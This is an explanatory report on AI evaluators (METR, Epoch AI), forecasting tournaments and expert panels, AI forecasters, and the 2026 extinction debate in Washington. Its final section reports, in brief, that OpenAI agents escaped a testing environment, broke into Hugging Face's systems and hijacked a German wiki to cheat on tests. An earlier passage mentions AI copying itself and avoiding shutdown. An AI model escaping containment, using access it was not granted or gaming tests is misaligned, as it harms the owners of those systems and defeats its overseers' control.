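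Government bodies have adopted the method as well as the results. The UK AI Security Institute measured the length of cyberattack tasks that models could complete unaided, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. METR now runs its tests on Inspect, free software that the institute developed. Companies use similar measures to judge their own models. Anthropic keeps a version of Epoch AI's index that includes its unreleased models, and reports the trend in the documents it publishes with new models.

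### Funding and access

METR is funded by donations, including a large grant from the Audacious Project, a funding programme run by the organisers of TED talks. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. Epoch AI's largest donor has been Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI also does paid work, and one contract damaged its reputation.

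In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know who the customer was. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that it should have insisted on telling them, and said the contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI had kept some back for its own tests. Outsiders had good reason to want a later test, and when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%. The lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated,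 because the released model was a different version with less computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

METR depends on companies more for access than for money. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has also disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

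The comparison with auditors is fair, especially as companies now cite METR's work as a reason to trust them. But METR has also criticised the companies it reviews. In May 2026 it judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk that its models would automate AI research (METR, 2026). It then prepared an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. A reviewer with no independence would be unlikely to have published the first review, though a reviewer that Anthropic could exclude might still criticise it more cautiously than a regulator would.

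Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, Reuters reported, but the rules changed during the autumn. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six people received company computers and desks but could not see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risk but kept the right to remove narrowly defined information. METR may publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

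### The report on Anthropic

In a separate investigation from 12 August to 29 October, METR tested how well such arrangements work by examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November.

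METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The best public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR gave these answers very little weight.

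The index counts tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Both findings could be right, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

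Readers cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Earlier cuts had mattered much less. After METR's review of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR employee, told LessWrong readers that none of the removed material had affected its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies, said much the same about its own removed material, with exceptions marked in the text.

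Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that a full account of the causes would be commercially sensitive and give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. That, he said, would increase the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable for technical methods, but it also suits the company's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material it covers. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted. News that its research had doubled in speed could attract investors as well as alarm regulators.

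On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz thought that the findings had moved many people's timelines earlier. His own changed little because he had expected the findings, and he was more surprised that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration. His account is useful evidence that the report affected opinion among people who follow AI closely, but he does not say how many changed their timelines or give their forecasts before and after.

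Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had argued six weeks earlier, in a personal capacity, that evidence about risk should be public. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on "opaque judgment". Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see the full report. They could then examine METR's reasons without publishing the details that Anthropic says would help its competitors.

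## 2022 to 2026: forecasting tournaments and expert panels are scored against events

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tries to answer questions that no test can settle in advance, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It recruits people with good forecasting records or relevant knowledge, asks for their reasons and pays them for accuracy. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments on world politics identified the first superforecasters.

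### The 2022 tournament

The institute's first large project was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and specialists in the various dangers. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast first alone, then in teams within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's arguments. The incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

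The institute could not score forecasts about 2100 in time to award prizes, so for distant questions it also asked participants to predict one another's answers, and scored those predictions. A participant who thinks the others are careful and honest should expect their answers to be close to the truth, but one who thinks they are all making the same mistake will score best by predicting that mistake.

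These were the median estimates at the end of the tournament. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, and a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
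| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The AI experts thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the original hope that subject experts and skilled forecasters would converge on good answers.

One possible reason is that many experts chose their field because they were already worried. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But superforecasters earned their title on questions where predicting little change usually works, and that habit could also mislead them.

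Journalists can report very different numbers depending on which group they cite. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gave the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as near 3%, without mentioning that this was the experts' figure. The article was mainly about an MIT study in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. That study counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, so its percentages are not comparable with the tournament's.

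### Sceptics and worried experts look for the source of their disagreement

In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, whom it chose because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven were worried AI experts. The results appeared in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Neither group moved far towards the other. At the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%.

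The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds about 2100. In a good crux, each answer is reasonably likely and at least one would change people's minds substantially. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty. If they judged their own reactions correctly, the groups could agree about everything that had happened in AI by 2030 and still disagree about the danger.

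The two groups were much closer on a question that covered a longer period and a broader range of outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Many sceptics, then, thought AI could do serious harm, but they expected dangerous changes to come slowly enough for people to respond, and they wanted stronger evidence before accepting that this century would be exceptional. The study had only eleven people on each side, so it is better evidence about how such disagreements work than about how common each view is.

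### A monthly panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and planned to run it for three years. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry, 20 of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Each month they forecast measurable things, such as benchmark scores or the share of electricity that AI uses, and explain their reasons.

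In the early results, groups of experts differed little, although economists have a reputation for doubting AI and company employees for believing in it. The institute compared pairs of groups 408 times on questions about the pace of AI and found a significant difference in 7.8% of cases, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The disagreements were between individuals. On whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave a probability of at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter 30% or less. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one.

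The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of when AGI would arrive. It defines AGI as a system that can do at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the superforecasters also gave 80%. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

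The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives by 2100, to which they gave an 80% chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 was therefore half of that, or roughly 40%. Their conditional forecast reached 75% in 2065, or about 60% overall, so an unconditional median would fall between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

The institute at first misinterpreted the answers to one of its questions. It had described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the closest to reality. The average answer for the fastest scenario was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. But a panelist could think the scenario impossible and still answer 25%, if they were certain that a quarter of the panel would choose it whatever happened. A reader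 of the Effective Altruism Forum spotted the problem, and titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* timelines model, described it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute corrected its report and its post within weeks.

### A survey that was 21 months old when it appeared

AI Impacts carried out the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, gives the main results. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and used 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the most advanced AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less in such venues.

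The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. The odd gap between the dates for tasks and occupations, which had appeared in 2016, remained, at 56 years.

The median probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from about 16% to 18%. People tend to guess round numbers, and just 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so a fairly small number of changed answers could have moved the median from one round number to the next. The result also depends heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% on a similar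 question before it began.

The same researchers disagreed about the pace of AI development, with 34% saying a faster pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years and 34% saying a slower one. The spread of false information was a substantial or extreme concern for 83% of them, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. A researcher can put a 10% chance on disaster and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes, so these results are compatible, but campaigners on each side usually quote only one of them.

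### Forecasts and outcomes

Enough of these questions now have answers to compare the forecasts with events. The institute scored its tournament in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* after 38 of 172 questions had resolved. In October 2026, Todd compared many of the later forecasts with events.

| Forecast | When made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
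| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | 2022 | Happened in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025: median in a survey that Epoch AI analysed | Around the start of 2025 | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030: Todd | August 2025 or later | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030: LEAP experts | November and December 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed; Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025 |
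| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | April and May 2026 | 3.1 hours, published on 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026: superforecasters | Before July 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company has $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026: *AI 2027* | April 2025 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
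| AI solves an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty: AI researchers' median about 2054 | December 2024 | Claimed by OpenAI in September 2026; awaiting verification |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026: top forecasters, 5% | Summer 2026 | Same claim; awaiting verification |
| AI assists 4% of work by the end of 2025: most LEAP panelists | 2025 | 5.7% |
| No large effect on GDP or employment yet: most forecasters | 2025 | None so far |
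| White-collar employment grows 2% by 2030: LEAP experts | 2025 | Not yet known |

Nearly everyone expected AI to improve at mathematics and programming more slowly than it did. The tournament's superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on its three AI benchmarks and the Olympiad, and its experts assigned 24.6%. If the Olympiad alone is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

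The most surprising result is OpenAI's claim that its AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid motion. Mathematicians may need years to check the proof. In October, OpenAI claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, the median researcher's forecast from December 2024 was about 28 years too late. LEAP asked an easier question, whether AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving one of the prize problems. Its median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. He credits the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt with one of the few correct predictions, which Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

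The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of programming problems, the level experts had expected at the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, but not always the same one, and together they had solved three. The median expert forecast was still far too low, but the result is less dramatic than it looks because each problem was worth almost seven percentage points.

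People who followed AI closely made the best benchmark forecasts. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering that the *AI 2027* team also used. The median forecast for computer use was somewhat low, at 60% against an actual 72.6%, and the one for Cybench, a test of hacking, was 20 points too low. *AI 2027* was also among the closest forecasts, since its team estimated that progress had run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, although it underestimated revenue. Todd's forecast of six hours for the 80% time horizon still looked plausible in October.

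Todd also thinks that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that doubling or tripling their timelines would have given good forecasts. He suggests reading "in six months" as six to 18 months. This rule fits some of their statements better than others. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025, which it did not. In May 2025, Dario Amodei warned of 10% to 20% unemployment within one to five years. This had not happened by late 2026, but his range extended to 2030.

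Todd blames his errors on doubting that the faster growth since 2024 would last and on misreading a curve that rises by a constant factor. On such a curve, an improvement that takes a score from 2% to 4% will later take it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will therefore fall behind as scores become high enough to matter.

Forecasters were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes asking his readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them, even though any reader could have entered a range as wide as 0 to 100.

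Forecasts have not always underestimated AI progress, however. *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in Asterisk, reviewed the 32 milestones in the first AI Impacts survey and found that the researchers surveyed in 2016 had, on the whole, judged the pace "just right" up to 2023. Open Philanthropy examined an earlier Metaculus tournament and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated it on other measures, including some economic ones.

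### What short-range misses imply about extinction

Superforecasters thought AI was unlikely to win a gold medal in mathematics or cause human extinction. They were wrong about the medal, which is some reason to doubt their extinction forecast too. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly will probably also expect plenty of time to make it safe, and should now revise both beliefs.

The probability that a rogue AGI causes human extinction by 2100 is the chance that AGI is built by then multiplied by the chance that, once built, it causes extinction. LEAP's superforecasters put the first at about 80%. If the tournament's superforecasters held the same view in 2022, their extinction estimate of 0.38% implies about 0.48% for the second. Even if they had been certain that AGI would arrive by 2100, their total would have risen only to 0.48%, far below the experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement must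 therefore come from the second factor, and a score on a mathematics test is weak evidence about it. Faster progress could raise the second factor too, by leaving less time to prepare, but the two sides disagree about how much.

The tournament's results support this caution. When the institute sorted participants by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, the more accurate ones were about as worried about extinction as the others, with all correlations close to zero. This is weak evidence either way, because the specialist and superforecaster groups all performed about equally well and only a minority of the questions were about AI.

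The list of misses also contains less information than its length suggests. From late 2024, the arrival of reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming at the same time. Someone who failed to predict that one change would then have missed FrontierMath, the Olympiad and LiveCodeBench Pro together. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as that of

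*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent questions. With five questions and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.2. Five embarrassing misses may thus be worth little more than one.

Benchmarks are also not a random sample of what AI might do. Researchers build tests that look hard but reachable, and companies then work to pass them, so questions about popular benchmarks will mostly cover the areas where AI improves fastest. LEAP's organisers at least chose their questions before they knew the answers. Todd could choose which of those questions to discuss, although he included several that made him look bad.

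The forecasts that held up were mostly about the economy. Forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and so far they have been right. In the tournament, superforecasters expected slower technological change than experts did, which led them to underestimate progress in AI but made their forecasts for green technology more accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts did better on AI, so the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

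A formula that simply continued the existing trend beat the typical forecaster in the tournament, and the median forecast of all participants did not beat the formula. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The result also shows that the superforecasters' instinct is a limited guide to AI, where continuing the trend often means predicting something that seems absurd.

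Todd has a stake in the argument because he founded 80,000 Hours and writes a newsletter about AGI. In March 2025 he argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many critics accused him of believing company hype. An article showing that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress vindicates him against those critics, even though he also faults his own forecasts. Most of the outcomes he cites are public, so readers can check them, but his conclusion about who was roughly right depends partly on which company leaders and statements he counts.

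Good forecasters may do badly on subjects other than AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) covers a study of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A good overall record is therefore limited evidence of accuracy on any single subject, including extinction.

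### From capabilities to politics

Members of the AI safety community who predicted fast progress now have a good record, but Cleo Nardo, a member of LessWrong, argued on 1 December 2026 against trusting them about everything else on that basis. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) wrote that the community's "alpha", an investor's word for an advantage over the market, came mostly from taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously when others found the results too strange. Nardo argued that this method worked while the future of AI depended mainly on technology.

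Nardo thinks it increasingly depends on politics, international relations, the economy and culture. Extrapolating trends can't show whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, who influences President Trump's views on AI, or whether job losses will cause a backlash, and against whom. The community also has a worse record on these questions. Nardo cites its mistakes about propaganda, a divided internet and Chinese centralisation, which earlier reviews of Kokotajlo's scenarios also found.

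The argument is a sound warning about borrowed credibility. Two scenarios written largely by the same person are a small sample, but the tournament also supports the warning, because people who knew more about a technology were not better forecasters overall.

Nardo's third claim, that forecasting has become harder, is weaker. Nardo points out that *AI 2027* gives two endings and wide ranges of dates, while the story Kokotajlo wrote alone in 2021 described a single future, even though the later team had more people, more time and a shorter period to cover. But Kokotajlo never expected the first story to stay accurate for long, and publishing wider ranges may simply be better practice. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also now assume no government intervention, so they don't try to predict whether governments will intervene.

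Superforecasters are the obvious candidates to forecast the politics of AI, since they made their reputations by forecasting elections, wars and treaties. A funder who wanted to know whether Congress will pass an AI law before AI automates research could ask political forecasters about the law and AI specialists about the research. But the two forecasts would not be independent, because a dramatic advance in AI might prompt Congress to act.

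### AI systems as forecasters

By the end of 2026, a funder could also ask an AI system for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters and the public on a changing set of questions. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). At the models' rate of improvement, about 0.016 a year, closing the gap would take about 15 months. The institute projected parity for late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

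In July 2026 it announced that AI had probably reached that point. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest to forecast many kinds of events, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best systems come from small companies that combine models from several developers, give each a part of the question to investigate and make them debate the answer. One start-up adds specialised paywalled data, and another is trying to score news pundits so that it knows which ones to believe.

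In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he now works with one of the start-ups.

The claim of parity is reasonable for groups but not for the very best individuals. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie:

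| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. But four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten. Wilson's earlier *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reported the spring result in September.

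In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters. It noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median superforecaster on a preliminary table in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. On questions drawn from prediction markets, superforecasters scored about 0.039 and the best AI 0.059. The company has an interest in the answer, and its figures predate the summer, but a ranking that changes within a month is poor evidence. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company also complained that the institute's blog had left out nuance from a LEAP report on when AI would overtake superforecasters.

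Another common test is to ask a model about past events without telling it what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, casts doubt on claims of parity based on this method, because information about the outcome often leaks into the model's training data or search results. The live contests avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due.

The biggest change is in cost. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, until recently, getting a top-quality forecast on a new question meant hiring a team of superforecasters for thousands of dollars and waiting weeks. A legislator's aide can now get such a forecast quickly and cheaply, then ask fifty variations. The aide will mostly want conditional forecasts, such as how likely a serious AI accident is if Congress passes a particular law. About a year before Alexander wrote,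 the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI had improved since then, but still ranked it below top superforecasters.

Conditional forecasts are hard to check, even when a person makes them, because only one of the two conditions ever occurs. If Congress doesn't pass a law, nobody learns how many accidents there would have been with it. A correct conditional forecast can also lead to a bad decision. In the following invented example, trouble with AI makes Congress more likely to pass the law, and the law halves the risk of a serious accident whether or not there is trouble.

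| 1,000 possible futures | Futures with the law | Accidents with the law | Futures without it | Accidents without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is causing trouble (400) | 300 | 90 (30%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| AI is causing little trouble (600) | 60 | 3 (5%) | 540 | 54 (10%) |
| All futures | 360 | 93 (26%) | 640 | 114 (18%) |

A perfect conditional forecaster would report a 26% chance of an accident if the law passes and 18% if it does not, and an aide might conclude that the law is dangerous. To see the law's actual effect, the aide would have to separate the two kinds of future. AI forecasters could easily do this for many more factors than a person has patience for. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. But somebody still has to think of the factors that matter, and no record of real events can confirm that the list was complete.

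The institute's answer is to practise on *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what that decision caused. Alexander hopes that, in moving from ordinary to causal questions, AI will lose about as much accuracy in the game as in the real world. That seems worth testing, though a game has fixed rules and its designers decided which causes exist.

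Alexander writes that the top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. Adding more AI forecasters may not help much, because most rely on the same few underlying models and tend to make the same mistake.

Predictions decades ahead are harder still to validate. Text from 2026 includes information about how the previous twenty years turned out, so a model trained on it can't be fairly tested on forecasting those years from 2006. A new forecast for 2046 can't be scored until then. The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament is due to resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

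## September to December 2026: warnings of extinction reach a mass audience and meet a backlash

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In early September, Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki earlier that year and used it to cheat in tests, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

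Also in July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It got far less attention than Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. When he left, he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

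Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that the more senior people at AI companies were, the more they tended to worry. Hubinger and Coxon both said that current models could not cause extinction, but they feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

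By the next day, Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A copy of the post in Geudens (2026), *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, shows 167 million views, 783,000 likes and 162,000 reposts. X counts repeat views, so fewer people saw the post than the view counts suggest.

### How Washington reacted

Members of both parties responded on 9 September. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on a television talk show, "This is scary stuff." He and the Democrat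 Amy Klobuchar hoped to advance a bill she was writing to make developers test their models with government experts. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* described these proposals but found little sign that Congress would pass any.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, with outside monitors, government involvement and eventually an international agreement that included China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access to its offices and systems the following month.

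On 14 September President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report. He also called the risks a "hoax" and people who wanted a slowdown "treasonists". Vice President Vance was more measured but suspicious of the companies' motives. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, thought that the United States would lose the race to China if it regulated hastily, and that AI companies should "self-police".

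The disagreement only partly followed party lines. On 15 September Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington and called for urgent laws to slow AI down, according to Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*. The same day, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But the House was in recess until November, and Johnson had ruled out an emergency session, so no federal law was likely before the midterm elections.

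The AI safety community found it much easier to get meetings. Nate Soares had arranged to see one representative in Washington, and about six came through the room asking how much time was left and what they should do, according to an account Mowshowitz quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Mowshowitz also reports that Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had convinced Representative Greg Casar that AI could cause extinction. Casar later joined Sanders in seeking a ban on superintelligence. This is better evidence of the book's influence than MIRI's earlier remarks about unnamed members of Congress, because it identifies a legislator and a proposal. But Mowshowitz shares the book's concerns, and Casar might have backed a ban anyway after the events of the summer.

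The Senate hearing on rogue AI on 30 September, where Kokotajlo testified, gave a better idea of how much legislators had learned. A pseudonymous observer quoted by Mowshowitz thought that most of the senators understood terms such as "misalignment" and "recursive self-improvement", and that all of them wanted new legislation and tougher liability for developers. One senator asked whether Congress should make recursive self-improvement illegal. The senators disagreed about China. One argued that a state so tightly controlled would never let AI systems get out of control, so there was no real race, while another said that China did not care about human life. The observer was delighted by the hearing but acknowledged that it involved only a small part of Congress.

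### Why an old warning found new listeners

Hubinger had said much the same thing in Berkeley in the summer of 2022, when he told a small group that an AI which believed it could kill people would probably do so. He was three years out of university and worked at an obscure nonprofit, and few people outside the field noticed. La Nación's *Durante años advirtieron que la IA podría matar a todos los humanos* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post article, contrasts that talk with his September 2026 post, which drew tens of millions of views.

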